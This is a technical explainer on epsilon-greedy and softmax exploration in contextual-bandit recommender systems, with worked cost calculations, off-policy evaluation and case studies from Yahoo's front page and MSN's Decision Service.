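# Epsilon-greedy and softmax exploration in deployed systems: reward, information and fallback to a known policy

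## How epsilon-greedy and softmax choose, and what their parameters cost

Epsilon-greedy and softmax are two rules for making choices partly at random. Engineers use them in systems that learn from the results of their own choices, such as a news site that picks a lead story and counts the clicks. Such a system gets results only for the options it takes, so if it always takes the one with the best record so far, it may never find out that another is better. Its designers therefore make it take some options that do not look best, which is called exploration. Taking the option that looks best is called exploitation. Each rule has a parameter that sets the balance between the two. In epsilon-greedy, epsilon (ε) is the share of decisions made by a random draw. In softmax, the temperature sets how evenly the choices are spread across the options.

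Epsilon-greedy remains widely used, although more refined methods exist. *PinDCO* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses it on live traffic to choose which version of an advertisement to show. *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* (Che and McInerney, 2025) attributes the popularity of uniform random exploration in recommendation systems to engineering constraints and its ability to work with any prediction model.

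### One round on a news page

The formal setting is the contextual bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, because gamblers facing a row of them learn only what the machine they play pays out. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a general Microsoft service for such problems, with a news page as one example.

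1. A reader opens the page. The system has some information about the reader, such as location and the topics of stories read before. This is the context.
2. The system applies its policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability in that context, and draws one action. Here the actions are the articles that could go in the top slot.
3. The reader clicks or does not click. The reward is 1 or 0.
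4. The system records the context, the action, the reward and the propensity, which is the probability it had given to the action it took. It then uses the record to update its policy.

Step 3 separates this problem from ordinary supervised learning. The label "cat" on a photograph can be used to check any guess about it, but a click on a sports article doesn't reveal whether the same reader would have clicked on politics. In *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, Slivkins (2019) asks of an algorithm that always chooses arm 1 (an arm is an action), "how would it know if arm 2 is better?"

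*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) gives the standard example of how a greedy system, one that always takes the action with the highest average reward, can fail. A page shows each of two articles once. By chance, the better article gets no click and the worse one gets a click, so their average rewards are 0 and 1. The system then shows the worse article. Its average falls as more readers ignore it but never reaches 0, because it has one click on record, so the better article is never shown again. More traffic does not help, because it only produces data about the worse article. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) reports that later work proved such failures keep a substantial probability even when the greedy algorithm starts with many samples of each action.

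Greedy systems do better in practice than this suggests. In *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018) turned more than 500 labelled datasets into bandit problems by hiding the outcome of every action but the chosen one. The greedy method came a close second overall, ahead of most methods that explore on purpose. Their explanation is that varied contexts produce some exploration, because a policy that picks different articles for different readers tries many articles anyway. They also warn that greedy can fail arbitrarily badly on problems that need deliberate exploration, and that its logs are unfit for evaluating other policies later. According to *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026), exploration loses some reward throughout, while a greedy policy loses heavily only in runs where it settles on a bad action. That loss then grows with every further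 decision, so the case for exploring is stronger for a system that will run for a long time.

### Epsilon-greedy and its loss per decision

Suppose there are K actions. With probability ε the system draws one of them uniformly at random, and otherwise it follows a default policy. The probability of action a is then

p(a) = (1 − ε)·1{a = default} + ε/K

where 1{a = default} equals 1 if a is the action the default policy picks in this context, and 0 if not. The random draw can land on the default's own pick, so with ten articles and ε = 0.1 the default's article gets probability 0.91 and each of the others 0.01.

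Pinterest's version of the rule instead gives the top-scoring action exactly 1 − ε and divides ε among the others, so the probabilities in the same example are 0.9 for the top action and about 0.011 for each of the others. The difference between the two versions is small with many actions but large with two. At ε = 0.1, the lower-scoring of two actions gets 0.05 under the formula above and 0.1 under Pinterest's.

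The cost follows in two lines. Let V_d be the average reward of the default policy and V_u the average reward of uniform choice over the same contexts. A system that follows the default with probability 1 − ε and chooses uniformly with probability ε earns (1 − ε)·V_d + ε·V_u on average. Against the default alone it gives up

V_d − [(1 − ε)·V_d + ε·V_u] = ε·(V_d − V_u)

per decision. The loss is proportional to ε, so doubling exploration doubles the cost. It also depends on how bad a random action is. A page that chooses among articles an editor has already approved has a small gap between V_d and V_u. A system whose list includes some really harmful actions has a large one, and should probably shorten the list before anyone tunes ε.

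Che and McInerney split the loss in a similar way, but they measure it as regret, the shortfall against always taking the best action. In their version, the expected regret for one user is ε times the regret of a uniform choice plus (1 − ε) times the regret of the greedy choice. The second term arises when the action the system currently rates highest is not the best one. The reason to explore is that the resulting data can reduce this term for later users.

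If rewards cannot be negative, V_u is at least zero and the system keeps at least (1 − ε) of the default's reward. At ε = 0.1, a page whose default gets clicks on 5% of displays would still get clicks on at least 4.5%, even if no random display got a click. This bound applies to the average over decisions, not to any single decision. It also fails when rewards can be negative, since a random action may then lose more than the default earns.

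The strength of the guarantee depends on the default policy. Agarwal and colleagues allow the default to be either the rule that was previously in production or the learner's current best guess. If it is the old rule, V_d is a figure the operator has watched for months. If it is the learner's policy, the system keeps (1 − ε) of whatever that policy currently earns. Suppose a faulty data feed produces a model that earns 2% where the old rule earned 5%. At ε = 0.1, the guaranteed minimum is then 1.8%, regardless of what the old rule earned. Operators still have a good reason to make the learner's policy the default, because a page that keeps the old rule collects data but gains nothing from it until somebody changes the default.

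### Softmax

Epsilon-greedy's random draw treats a close runner-up and an obvious failure alike. Softmax exploration, also called Boltzmann exploration, gives more probability to actions with higher scores, where a score is usually a predicted or average reward:

p(a) = exp(λ·score(a)) / Σ_b exp(λ·score(b))

The sum runs over all K actions, and λ is one over the temperature. According to *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014), a temperature of zero gives the greedy choice and a very high temperature gives uniform choice. A large λ is therefore close to greedy, and a λ near zero is close to uniform.

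If three articles have predicted click rates of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01, then at λ = 100 the exponents are 5, 4 and 1, and the exponentials are about 148, 55 and 2.7. Dividing each exponential by their sum gives the probability of showing each article.

| Predicted click rate | Probability at λ = 100 (temperature 0.01) | Probability at λ = 200 (temperature 0.005) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
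| 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.0003 |

If the predictions are right, the λ = 100 setting loses about 3.2 clicks per 1,000 decisions compared with always showing the first article. Epsilon-greedy would lose the same number at ε of about 0.19, showing the second and third articles with probability 0.064 each. For the same loss, softmax therefore collects about four times as much data on the close competitor and about a fifth as much on the weak article. This is a good way to divide the data unless the weak article's low score comes from bad luck.

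The two rules also respond differently when scores change. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, compares them on two actions with ε = 0.1 and a temperature of 1. When the scores are 4.90 and 5.10, epsilon-greedy chooses the actions with probabilities 0.05 and 0.95, while softmax uses 0.45 and 0.55. If the scores shift slightly to 5.05 and 4.95, epsilon-greedy swaps its two probabilities, but softmax moves only to about 0.53 and 0.48. When the scores are 1 and 9, epsilon-greedy still gives the worse action a probability of 0.05, while softmax gives it almost zero.

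Softmax's choices depend on λ times the difference between two scores, so the effect of a given λ depends on the units. If an engineer expresses the same three click rates in percent, as 5, 4 and 1, and leaves λ at 100, the first article gets practically every display. A λ that suits one system is therefore a poor guide for another. A retrained model whose predictions are more spread out will also explore less, even if λ stays the same. With epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 means the same whatever the scores are.

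Softmax also has no built-in minimum probability. The third article's 0.0003 at λ = 200 amounts to one display in about 3,400 decisions, and a slightly larger λ would make it rarer still. The usual repair is to mix in some uniform choice:

p(a) = ε/K + (1 − ε)·softmax(a)

With three articles and ε = 0.03, every article has at least a 0.01 probability of being chosen. The loss in average reward from this floor has the same form as before, ε times the difference between the average reward of the softmax policy and that of uniform choice.

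Softmax also gives a score based on five displays as much weight as one based on five million. In *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017) analysed what happens when an operator starts with a small λ and raises it over time. If λ rises too slowly, the system keeps taking poor actions even after it has estimated every average correctly. If it rises too fast, an early run of bad luck can shut out the best action for good. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, and the better one gives 1 slightly more than half the time and 0 otherwise. If λ exceeds twice the logarithm of the round number from the start, a few early zeros can permanently shut out the better action. They conclude that softmax on plain averages limits regret no better than epsilon-greedy.

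That result concerns a small number of actions. Overman and Bayati (2026) prove in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* that the same kind of rule does nearly as well as possible when there are very many actions and a fair share of them are close to the best. In that case, when softmax chooses an action other than the one it currently estimates to be best, the alternative is usually almost as good. These conditions seem more likely to hold for a large catalogue than for a page with ten articles, though the theorem also assumes there is no context.

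Other methods use the learner's uncertainty about rewards to choose actions. Upper-confidence-bound methods calculate the highest average reward that the data so far plausibly allow for each action, then take the action with the highest value. Thompson sampling draws one possible set of average rewards, with probabilities given by the learner's current beliefs, and takes the action that is best in that draw. Bietti and colleagues note that both are often intractable on large, sparse data and make strong assumptions about the model, which helps to explain why many production teams stay with the simpler rules.

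### What the records are good for

Exploration data can improve the learner's own model. Hao and colleagues trained Pinterest's model with and without exploration data, keeping the amount of training data the same. On one standard measure of prediction quality, the model's gain over using no such model was slightly larger with exploration data, at 0.171% compared with 0.164% without it.

The other use is to estimate how a policy would have done without running it. Each record holds a context x, an action a, a reward r and a propensity p. For a new policy π that picks one action in each context, the inverse propensity scoring estimate from N records is

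V̂(π) = (1/N) · Σ_t 1{π(x_t) = a_t} · r_t / p_t

The formula uses only the records where the new policy would have taken the same action as the system, and weights each by one over that action's propensity. An action with propensity 0.01 appears in about one record in a hundred, so each appearance counts a hundred times. The estimate is correct on average if the logging policy (the one that produced the records) gave some probability to every action the new policy might take. A system with ε = 0 and a fixed default does not meet that condition.

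An estimate that is right on average can still have a large error if the weights are huge. For a policy that always shows one particular article, with click rate r and a constant propensity p, the variance of a single term in the sum is r/p − r², so for small p the typical error of the whole estimate is about √(r/(pN)). With a click rate of 3%, a propensity of 0.01 and 100,000 records, that is about half a percentage point. With a propensity of 0.0003, as for the weak article under softmax, it is about 3 percentage points, as large as the click rate. The article has then been shown about 30 times and clicked perhaps once, and that click has a weight of more than 3,000.

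Agarwal and colleagues give the general form of this. The error shrinks with the square root of N times the smallest propensity, and under epsilon-greedy the smallest propensity is ε/K. In return, the error grows only logarithmically with the number of policies under comparison. They cite a figure of a billion policies for the data cost of 21 A/B tests, the usual experiments that run two versions side by side on random shares of traffic. Engineers can also cap the largest weights, and *Double Clipping* (2023) describes the standard way of doing so. This steadies the estimate, but the estimate is then no longer right on average. Neither remedy adds information about an action that the system hardly ever took. (A common summary of the damage is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would be about as informative.)

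### A worked price

For example, an operator might run a page with ten articles, where the default earns clicks on 5% of displays and choosing uniformly at random would earn clicks on 3%. The operator wants 1,000 random displays of a particular article.

At ε = 0.1, the page loses 0.1 × (0.05 − 0.03) = 0.002 clicks per decision, or 2 per 1,000. The random draw picks the given article with probability 0.1/10 = 0.01, so 1,000 random displays of it take about 100,000 decisions. At ε = 0.33, the rate that Microsoft's MSN home page used, the loss rises to 6.6 clicks per 1,000 decisions, but the probability rises to 0.033, so 1,000 displays take only about 30,300 decisions.

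| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks lost per 1,000 decisions | 2 | 6.6 |
| Decisions for 1,000 random displays of one article | 100,000 | about 30,300 |
| Total clicks lost | 200 | 200 |

The totals agree because ε cancels. Collecting n random displays of one article loses n·K·(V_d − V_u) clicks, here 1,000 × 10 × 0.02 = 200, and also yields about 1,000 random displays of each of the other nine. In a stable world, ε mostly sets how fast the information arrives. For a given n, the loss depends on the number of actions and the gap between the default and a random choice, so removing hopeless articles from the list lowers the loss by reducing both.

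Collecting data quickly matters when conditions change. A page with 10,000 decisions a day would need ten days at the lower rate and three at the higher one, and few news articles are worth showing after ten days. Early information is also worth more because the default can improve sooner. Che and McInerney tested early exploration in simulations built from film ratings, where users arrived in batches and the system updated only between batches. With five films and 5,000 users in ten equal batches, the best constant ε, chosen with hindsight, had an average regret of 0.145. Exploring on the whole first batch and never again reduced it to 0.074. But with ten films and 500 users, the constant rate had the lower regret, 0.496 against 0.625, because only 2% of users came in the first batch, and ten users are too few to learn from.

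With a constant ε, the system also keeps losing reward to exploration after there is little left to learn. Slivkins analyses a schedule in which ε falls roughly as one over the cube root of the number of rounds. Total regret then grows as the number of rounds to about the power 2/3. Methods that adjust their exploration to the rewards they observe reduce the power to 1/2. These results give the rate at which ε should shrink over time, but not the constant in front, which an operator has to choose. Che and McInerney report that the exploration rate is typically set ad hoc. They also mention minimum rates such as ε ≥ 0.1, which operators keep so that the logs stay usable for evaluation.

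### A default in the mix and a switch back to it

"Falling back on the default" has two meanings, and they offer different protection. In epsilon-greedy, every decision has some probability of choosing the default. This limits the average loss from the first round, without anyone having to detect a problem. It doesn't help if the default itself has gone bad, and the random draw can still pick the worst of the K actions, which happens with probability ε/K on every decision.

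Alternatively, the whole system can switch back to a policy the operator trusts when a check fails. Agarwal and colleagues suggest using inverse propensity estimates for the check. Their service can continuously estimate what a safe policy would have earned on the same traffic, and roll back the live policy if it falls too far behind. Until the first model is ready, the service uses a default that the customer supplies. Unlike mixing, a switch can catch a bad learned policy, but only if the check measures the right thing and only after the damage is large enough to show up in the data.

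How long that takes depends on ε. In the earlier example, the faulty model earned 2% where the old rule earned 5%. If the two always pick different articles from a list of ten, the old rule's picks appear in the log with propensity 0.01 at ε = 0.1. The gap of 3 percentage points reaches twice the typical error of the old rule's estimate only after about 22,000 decisions, by which time the page has lost about 640 clicks compared with following the old rule. At ε = 0.33, this takes fewer than 7,000 decisions. If the switch then turns off exploration along with the faulty model, the log will lack the data needed to judge whether a repaired model is safe to bring back. An operator can avoid this by continuing to explore with the old rule as the default.

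## Yahoo's front page and later tests: how much exploration is worth paying for

An operator can limit the reward lost to exploration by exploring on only part of the traffic. Researchers at Yahoo studied this arrangement for the Today Module, the panel on Yahoo's front page that featured one article with a large picture and a short summary. Human editors kept a small pool of articles for the panel, and the system picked one for each visitor. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes randomly splitting visits into two buckets. In the learning bucket, usually a small share of traffic, an algorithm such as epsilon-greedy explores and updates its estimate of each article's click rate. In the deployment bucket, the page always features the article with the highest current estimate, and the algorithm does not learn from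 the clicks.

The click rate in the learning bucket reflects the clicks lost to exploring, while the rate in the deployment bucket shows how good the learned policy is. Li and colleagues treat the deployment rate as more important because most visitors are in that bucket. The split keeps random articles away from those visitors, but it doesn't protect them from a bad estimate, since the deployment bucket uses new estimates immediately. The editors' pool probably did more to limit the damage, because even the worst choice was an article an editor had picked.

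### Replaying random traffic

The researchers compared algorithms by replaying a log of past visits to each one instead of running each one on live visitors. To collect the log, Yahoo featured an article drawn uniformly at random from the pool on a fraction of visits in May 2009 and recorded whether the visitor clicked.

1. The program takes the next logged visit and gives the algorithm the visitor's details and the list of available articles.
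2. The algorithm picks an article.
3. If the pick matches the article that Yahoo actually featured, the program counts the visit and any click, and the algorithm learns from the result.
4. If the pick does not match, the program discards the visit and the algorithm stays as it was.

With K articles in the pool, the algorithm's pick matches the logged article with probability 1/K, whichever article it picks. The matching visits are therefore a fair sample of those the algorithm would have had on the live page. Inverse propensity scoring, as described earlier, evaluates a fixed policy. Replay can also evaluate an algorithm that changes as it learns, because the algorithm learns only from visits where the log records the result of its own choice.

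The method keeps about one in every K logged visits. *Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Supervised Learning Guarantees* (Beygelzimer, Langford and colleagues, 2011), which used the same traffic, reports that the pool held about 21 articles at a time. With K at 21, the method would keep about 1.7 million of the 36 million visits that Yahoo logged from May 3 to 9.

Replay also assumes that visits are independent draws from an unchanging distribution, which is not quite true of a page whose editors keep adding and removing articles. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) acknowledge this in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, but report that the method was stable in practice and agreed well with live tests of several algorithms. They also warn that a longer log does not guarantee an accurate estimate for every learning algorithm, although it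 does for a fixed policy.

### Click rates in the two buckets

Li and colleagues tuned each algorithm on 4.7 million visits from May 1 and then ran it once on the log for May 3 to 9. They published only click rates relative to uniform random choice, so 1.5 means a click rate 50% higher than random choice achieved.

As ε rises from zero, the click rate in the learning bucket tends to rise and then fall, because the algorithm misses good articles when it explores too little and shows poor ones too often when it explores too much. The ε that gives the highest click rate is the best setting for a site where every visit is in the learning bucket. A site with a large deployment bucket should explore more, because most of its visitors benefit from the better estimates without seeing the random articles.

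In the test week, epsilon-greedy without any information about visitors scored 1.326 in the learning bucket and 1.596 in deployment. A policy that used hindsight to pick the articles with the highest overall click rates scored 1.615, so the learned policy was close to the best available without personalisation. The formula from the previous section can be used to estimate ε roughly. If greedy choices do equally well in both buckets, the learning bucket's score is (1 − ε) × 1.596 + ε × 1, which equals 1.326 when ε is about 0.45.

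An upper-confidence-bound method reached almost the same deployment rate, 1.594, with a learning rate of 1.569, so it gave up only about a tenth as many clicks to exploration. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to guided exploration, which focuses on articles whose click rates are still uncertain.

They also let the algorithms learn from only a random share of the visits, retuning the parameters each time. This imitates a smaller learning bucket, so weighting each bucket's click rate by its share of visits gives a single rate for the whole site. The two right-hand columns show these combined rates.

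| Share of visits in learning bucket | Epsilon-greedy, learning | Epsilon-greedy, deployment | Epsilon-greedy, whole site | Upper confidence bound, whole site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.326 | none | 1.33 | 1.57 |
| 30% | 1.326 | 1.541 | 1.48 | 1.57 |
| 20% | 1.273 | 1.549 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
| 10% | 1.326 | 1.465 | 1.45 | 1.53 |
| 5% | 1.292 | 1.409 | 1.40 | 1.54 |
| 1% | 1.139 | 1.234 | 1.23 | 1.35 |

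For epsilon-greedy, the best share of visits to use for exploration is around 20% or 30%; the difference between those two is too small to trust in single runs. Raising the share from 1% to 10% adds about 0.22 to the site's click rate, and raising it further to 20% adds only 0.04. These figures are for a site with about 1.7 million visits a week. A site with ten times the traffic could collect the same amount of data from 2% or 3% of its visits. With the upper-confidence-bound method, a separate deployment bucket brings no clear gain, because exploring loses so few clicks that the whole site can do it.

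Yahoo gave up more clicks to collect the random log. Visitors in that log clicked about 37% less often than they would have under the policy that epsilon-greedy learned, but Yahoo could use the log to test any number of algorithms.

### Cheap exploration and Exp4.P

Beygelzimer and colleagues used 41 million random visits from May 1 to 9 to test Exp4.P, an algorithm that spreads its choices over a very large set of policies. They sorted visitors into five clusters, and each policy names one article for each cluster. A policy's weight grows exponentially with its estimated reward plus a bonus if that estimate is still uncertain, which the older algorithm Exp4 doesn't include. The probability of showing an article depends on the total weight of the policies that name it, and can't fall below a set minimum. This resembles softmax with a floor, except that the scores are for whole policies.

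| | Exp4.P | Exp4 | Epsilon-greedy variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning bucket | 1.0525 | 1.0988 | 1.3827 |
| Deployment bucket | 1.6512 | 1.5309 | 1.4290 |

The algorithms rank in opposite orders in the two buckets. Epsilon-greedy lost the fewest clicks while learning but learned the worst policy. With 10% of visits in the learning bucket, the whole site would score about 1.59 under Exp4.P and 1.42 under epsilon-greedy. If the number of visits in the learning bucket stays fixed, Exp4.P scores higher across the site whenever that bucket holds less than about 40% of all visits. Below that share, an operator who judged the algorithms by their clicks in the learning bucket would pick the wrong one.

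Beygelzimer and colleagues also take the result as a sign that softmax-style exploration is worth its extra complexity. The evidence for this is weaker because the algorithms explored by very different amounts. The same rough calculation as before gives an ε of only about 0.11 here, while Exp4.P's learning rate of 1.05 means it did hardly better than random choice while learning. Epsilon-greedy did much better in the earlier Yahoo experiment, where ε was apparently several times higher. When Li and colleagues ran a separate copy of epsilon-greedy for each of five visitor clusters, it reached 1.742 in deployment, above Exp4.P's figure. This comparison is loose too, because the days and the details of the algorithms differ. A proper test would vary ε and compare the deployment rates of algorithms that lose the same number of clicks while learning.

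### The case for not exploring at all

The greedy method came a close second in the large comparison by Bietti and colleagues, which seems to conflict with Yahoo's results. Part of the explanation is that they scored each method by its average loss over every decision it made, as on a site where all visits are in the learning bucket. Epsilon-greedy also did badly by that measure at Yahoo.

Their main comparison used 330 datasets that had played no part in choosing the methods' settings. Greedy had 54 more significant wins than losses against epsilon-greedy. RegCB, a method based on confidence bounds, beat greedy by only 7 on the same measure, but that margin grew to 64 when the researchers encoded a right answer as 0 and a wrong one as 1, instead of −1 and 0. When they tuned every method separately on each dataset, greedy lost by 93 to Cover-NU, which explores only among actions that at least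 one of a varied set of learned policies would choose. Cover-NU had the most settings to tune, which helps in such a comparison. Most of the datasets were also simple, in that 404 of the 525 with a single correct label per example have only two possible actions.

Bietti and colleagues attribute the greedy algorithm's success to varied contexts, but they could not test how well that effect lasts, because their datasets do not change over time. On a news page, a greedy model may predict within the first hour that an article will not interest any kind of reader. If a later event makes the article interesting, the model will still not show it to anyone, whatever their context.

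Li, de Queiroz Casanova and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *RIE-Greedy*. They point out that the supporting results cover linear reward models, rich contexts and stable conditions, and that it is hard to check whether a real system's contexts vary enough. They still defend greedy choice, arguing that training a model can itself produce exploration.

The argument concerns boosted trees, a common type of prediction model. The training program adds small decision trees one at a time, checks each new version on data it has set aside, and stops when the predictions no longer improve. Because the program picks that data at random, two training runs on the same log can stop at different points and favour different actions.

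With two actions and no context, the first version of the model predicts the same reward for both, so the system chooses at random. The next tree adds the difference seen in the training half of the data. The program keeps that tree only if the same action also did better in the other half. For large samples, the probability of rejecting the tree equals the two-sided p-value in a test of whether the actions are equally good. After 100 trials of each action, with observed success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the probability of rejection is about 15%, so the action that looks worse has about an 8% chance of being chosen. This is close to what Thompson sampling would give it, and the chance shrinks as evidence accumulates.

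This kind of exploration mostly happens once per training run, whereas epsilon-greedy makes a new draw for every decision. Between runs the system follows one fitted model, so it usually has no useful propensities to record. An operator could estimate them only by retraining many times on the same data.

Li and colleagues tested the idea in simulations built from an email campaign with 50 offers and 113 facts about each customer. In a reduced version with 18 offers and two facts, early stopping clearly improved greedy choice, but carefully tuned softmax did better. In the full version with stable preferences, all the methods performed about equally well, including greedy choice without early stopping. When preferences shifted partway through, models with early stopping adapted faster, and additional exploration brought little or no gain. Li and colleagues advise practitioners who want to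 add exploration to start by giving actions that do not look best less than 5%, or even 2%, of the total probability.

The simulations probably overstate how well greedy choice performs. Each began with 1,000 random decisions, or about 20 per offer, so even the greedy policies had data from deliberate exploration. The researchers also described the shift in preferences as modest, and no new offers arrived. Greedy systems struggle when a long-ignored action becomes the best one, and the simulations did not isolate that case.

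### Exploration when models update rarely

Greedy did less well in Agarwal, McMahan and Xu (2023), *An Empirical Evaluation of Federated Contextual Bandit Algorithms*. In federated learning, users' devices keep their own data and send only model updates to a central server. A phone might suggest an emoji, see whether the user accepts it, and use the result to improve a shared model. Phones receive new versions only occasionally, so a bad policy can stay in use for a long time.

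The researchers simulated this with two public datasets. In one, the system had to identify handwritten characters from 62 possibilities, and in the other it had to choose a tag for a Stack Overflow question from 50. The only feedback was whether the system's guess was right. Training ran for 800 or 1,600 rounds, each with 64 randomly chosen users, and the researchers deployed a new model every 200 rounds. The system started from scratch, from a model trained on 100 users with full answers, or from a similar model trained on rewards that differed from the later ones.

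Exploration helped when the system started from nothing. It made little difference when the initial model was good and conditions stayed the same. When the rewards had changed, which the researchers consider the most realistic case, exploration helped substantially, especially on the tagging task. Deploying a new model every 40 rounds improved all the methods. The Bake-off's learners updated after every example, which may partly explain why greedy did better there.

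Softmax was the best method or close to it in every scenario. A more complex rule called FALCON did about as well, but it has two exploration parameters whose best values varied widely between tasks. The researchers therefore recommend softmax as the default. A temperature of 0.05 worked best in most scenarios and 0.1 in the one with changed rewards, while the best ε for epsilon-greedy was usually 0.05. At a fixed temperature, softmax also explored less as the model grew more confident, so the operator doesn't have to design an exploration schedule. However, a confident but wrong model will explore very little.

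The recommended temperature suits rewards between 0 and 1 where a good model is often right. It would be far too high for the news page in the previous section, where the predicted click rates were 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01. At a temperature of 0.05, that page would show the three articles with probabilities of 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20, which is not far from uniform.

### Calculating the exploration rate

Agarwal, McMahan and Xu found good parameters by running their simulations many times. A live system cannot do this, because each setting changes the data it collects. For recommendation platforms that update their models in batches, Che and McInerney propose calculating the exploration rate instead. Their method sets a separate rate ε_t for each batch t, so it can reproduce epsilon-greedy with a constant rate, a gradually declining rate, or explore-then-commit, in which the platform explores on all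 traffic at first and then stops.

The method needs a forecast of the number of users n_t in each batch and a prior, which is a rough statement of how much the rewards of new items are likely to vary. It then looks for the rates that maximise the expected total reward:

Σ_t n_t · E[ε_t · u + (1 − ε_t) · max_a m_t(a)]

Here u is the average reward of a random item under the prior, and m_t(a) is the reward the system will predict for item a when batch t arrives. Raising ε_t lowers the reward in batch t. It also adds random displays, which move later predictions further from the prior, so the highest prediction tends to be higher. The model gives the likely size of these movements, though not which items will turn out well. A program can therefore simulate the movements, calculate how a small change in each rate would affect the total, and adjust the rates step by step.

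The benefit of exploration levels off as data accumulates. Suppose there are two new items, and the noise in one user's reward and the uncertainty about each item's average both have a standard deviation of 1. Without data, choosing the item that looks better gains nothing over choosing at random. One random display of each item raises the expected gain per user to 0.40, four displays of each raise it to 0.50, and nine raise it to 0.54. Perfect knowledge would raise it only to 0.56. If many users are still to come, the first few displays are therefore very valuable, but later ones add little.

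Che and McInerney tested the method in their film-rating simulations, which used MovieLens and Netflix data, and recalculated the rates after every batch. In the case described earlier with ten films, 500 users and a very small first batch, the calculated schedule had an average regret of 0.320, compared with 0.496 for the best constant ε. With 5,000 users in ten equal batches, its average regret was 0.115, almost the same as exploring only in the first batch (0.114) and about half that of the best constant ε (0.227). The schedule also had lower regret than Thompson sampling in every setting. The researchers attribute this to Thompson sampling's tendency to keep exploring when little time is left to use the results.

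The calculated schedule's main advantage is that an operator need not know beforehand which simple rule fits the traffic. It was not always the best, however. With 15 Netflix films, 5,000 users and a small first batch, its regret was 0.157, against 0.104 for an explore-then-commit rule whose exploration period the researchers had chosen with hindsight. The method also assumes that preferences stay fixed, so it is not designed to keep checking items that did badly early on.

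Its formula also gives no value to logs that could help evaluate a future policy. The best exploration rate in the last batch is always zero, because no later users remain to benefit. In a test with ten MovieLens films and 5,000 users in equal batches, a minimum rate of 5% raised average regret from 0.115 to 0.157.

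## MSN and Azure Personalizer: exploration set as a share of traffic

The home page of MSN, Microsoft's news site, used an ε of 33%, so it chose an article at random on a third of its decisions, far more than the 5% minimum in Che and McInerney's test. The Decision Service, Microsoft's general service for contextual bandit problems, made the random choices. Agarwal and colleagues, who built it, knew of several failed attempts at contextual bandit learning and blamed many such failures on faulty exploration data. They therefore had one service handle the whole cycle, from the random choice to the updated model.

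### From a page request to a new model

MSN's editors chose and ranked the articles, about 20 on a typical day. For logged-in readers, the context included age, location and the kinds of stories they had clicked on before, while for others it was only location. Each decision then went through four steps.

1. Explore. A software library on MSN's web servers works out the epsilon-greedy probabilities for the current articles and draws one. It seeds its random number generator with the identifier of that decision, so engineers can reproduce the draw later.
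2. Log. The library sends the context, the chosen article and its propensity to a joining service. If the reader clicks, the browser sends a message with the same identifier. The joining service holds each record for ten minutes, adds any click that has arrived, and passes the record on.
3. Learn. A training program updates the policy with each completed record.
4. Deploy. Every five minutes MSN's servers receive a new model.

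With 20 articles and ε = 0.33, the model's first choice gets a probability of about 0.69 and each of the others gets 0.0165. The service learned from clicks on the most prominent slot, and MSN used the resulting policy to fill the other slots as well.

The system waits ten minutes before sending each record to the training program, whether or not the display was clicked. If it sent clicked records at once and the others only after ten minutes, the newest data would consist entirely of clicks. The wait also causes most of the delay in learning. When Agarwal and colleagues cut it to one second and removed the other adjustable delays, a new record was reflected in a usable policy in about seven seconds.

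### Why news favours a high epsilon

The choice of 33% depended on how often readers click and how long the articles' click rates stay roughly the same. Agarwal and colleagues measured this stability using three days of MSN records, comparing a policy trained on the first day with policies trained on each later day. The first-day policy reached only 73% of the fresh policy's click rate on day 2 and 46% on day 3. Even within one day, a policy trained on the first 80% of the records did only about 90% as well on the rest.

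These percentages compare an old model with a new one, but an operator also needs to compare the old model with the editors' ranking. By the end of its first day, the learned policy was 42% better than that ranking. If newly trained policies had the same lead on the next two days, the day-1 policy would have been about 4% better than the editors' ranking on day 2 and about 35% worse on day 3. The last good model, frozen, would therefore be a poor fallback for a news page. The editors' ranking is much better because people keep it up to date.

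Frequent retraining prevents this decay, but it needs a steady supply of recent data. Agarwal and colleagues give a rule of thumb for linear models. Before conditions change, the page should collect many more clicks than the number of actions times the number of features, which are the facts the model uses about the reader and the article. MSN had about 1,000 features per article, so by this rule a page choosing among 20 articles would need many more than 20,000 clicks.

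Suppose that "many more" means ten times as many, that readers click on 3% of random displays, and that the page handles 1,000 requests a second. Random displays would then supply the 200,000 clicks in 5.6 hours at ε = 0.33. At ε = 0.05 they would take 37 hours, and the oldest data would be stale by then. This estimate somewhat overstates the need for random displays, since the model also learns from clicks on its own choices. A policy that started from nothing also needed much less data than the rule suggests to beat the editors, overtaking them after 65,000 records, or about a minute of traffic at that request rate.

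### The tests against the editors' order

The earlier default was the editors' order, which several previous machine-learning systems had failed to beat. MSN compared that order with the Decision Service in A/B tests. On one segment of the page, the service raised the click rate by more than 25% over two weeks in December 2015, with daily gains between 18% and 55%. Agarwal and colleagues also report strong results on other parts of the page, but give no figures.

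Agarwal and Langford reported a 26% increase in clicks on MSN.com when they announced the deployment for Microsoft Research. The detailed results cover only one segment of the page, so that figure may not hold for the whole site.

Agarwal and colleagues do not say whether the click rate behind the service's gains includes the random displays. It probably does, because a service running epsilon-greedy shows random articles to some of its own readers. They also expected a more sophisticated exploration method to raise the click rate further, which suggests that exploration was holding it down.

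If the 25% gain is net of exploration, the learned policy must have done considerably better than that when it chose the article. Suppose a random article gets 60% as many clicks as the editors' choice. The learned policy's click rate relative to the editors', L, then satisfies 0.67·L + 0.33·0.6 = 1.25, so L is 1.57. The clicks lost to exploration would exceed the page's overall gain. If random articles got 90% as many clicks as the editors' choice, L would be 1.42 and the loss would be about half as large. Both figures assume that the random draw affected the whole segment, but it may have affected mainly the top slot.

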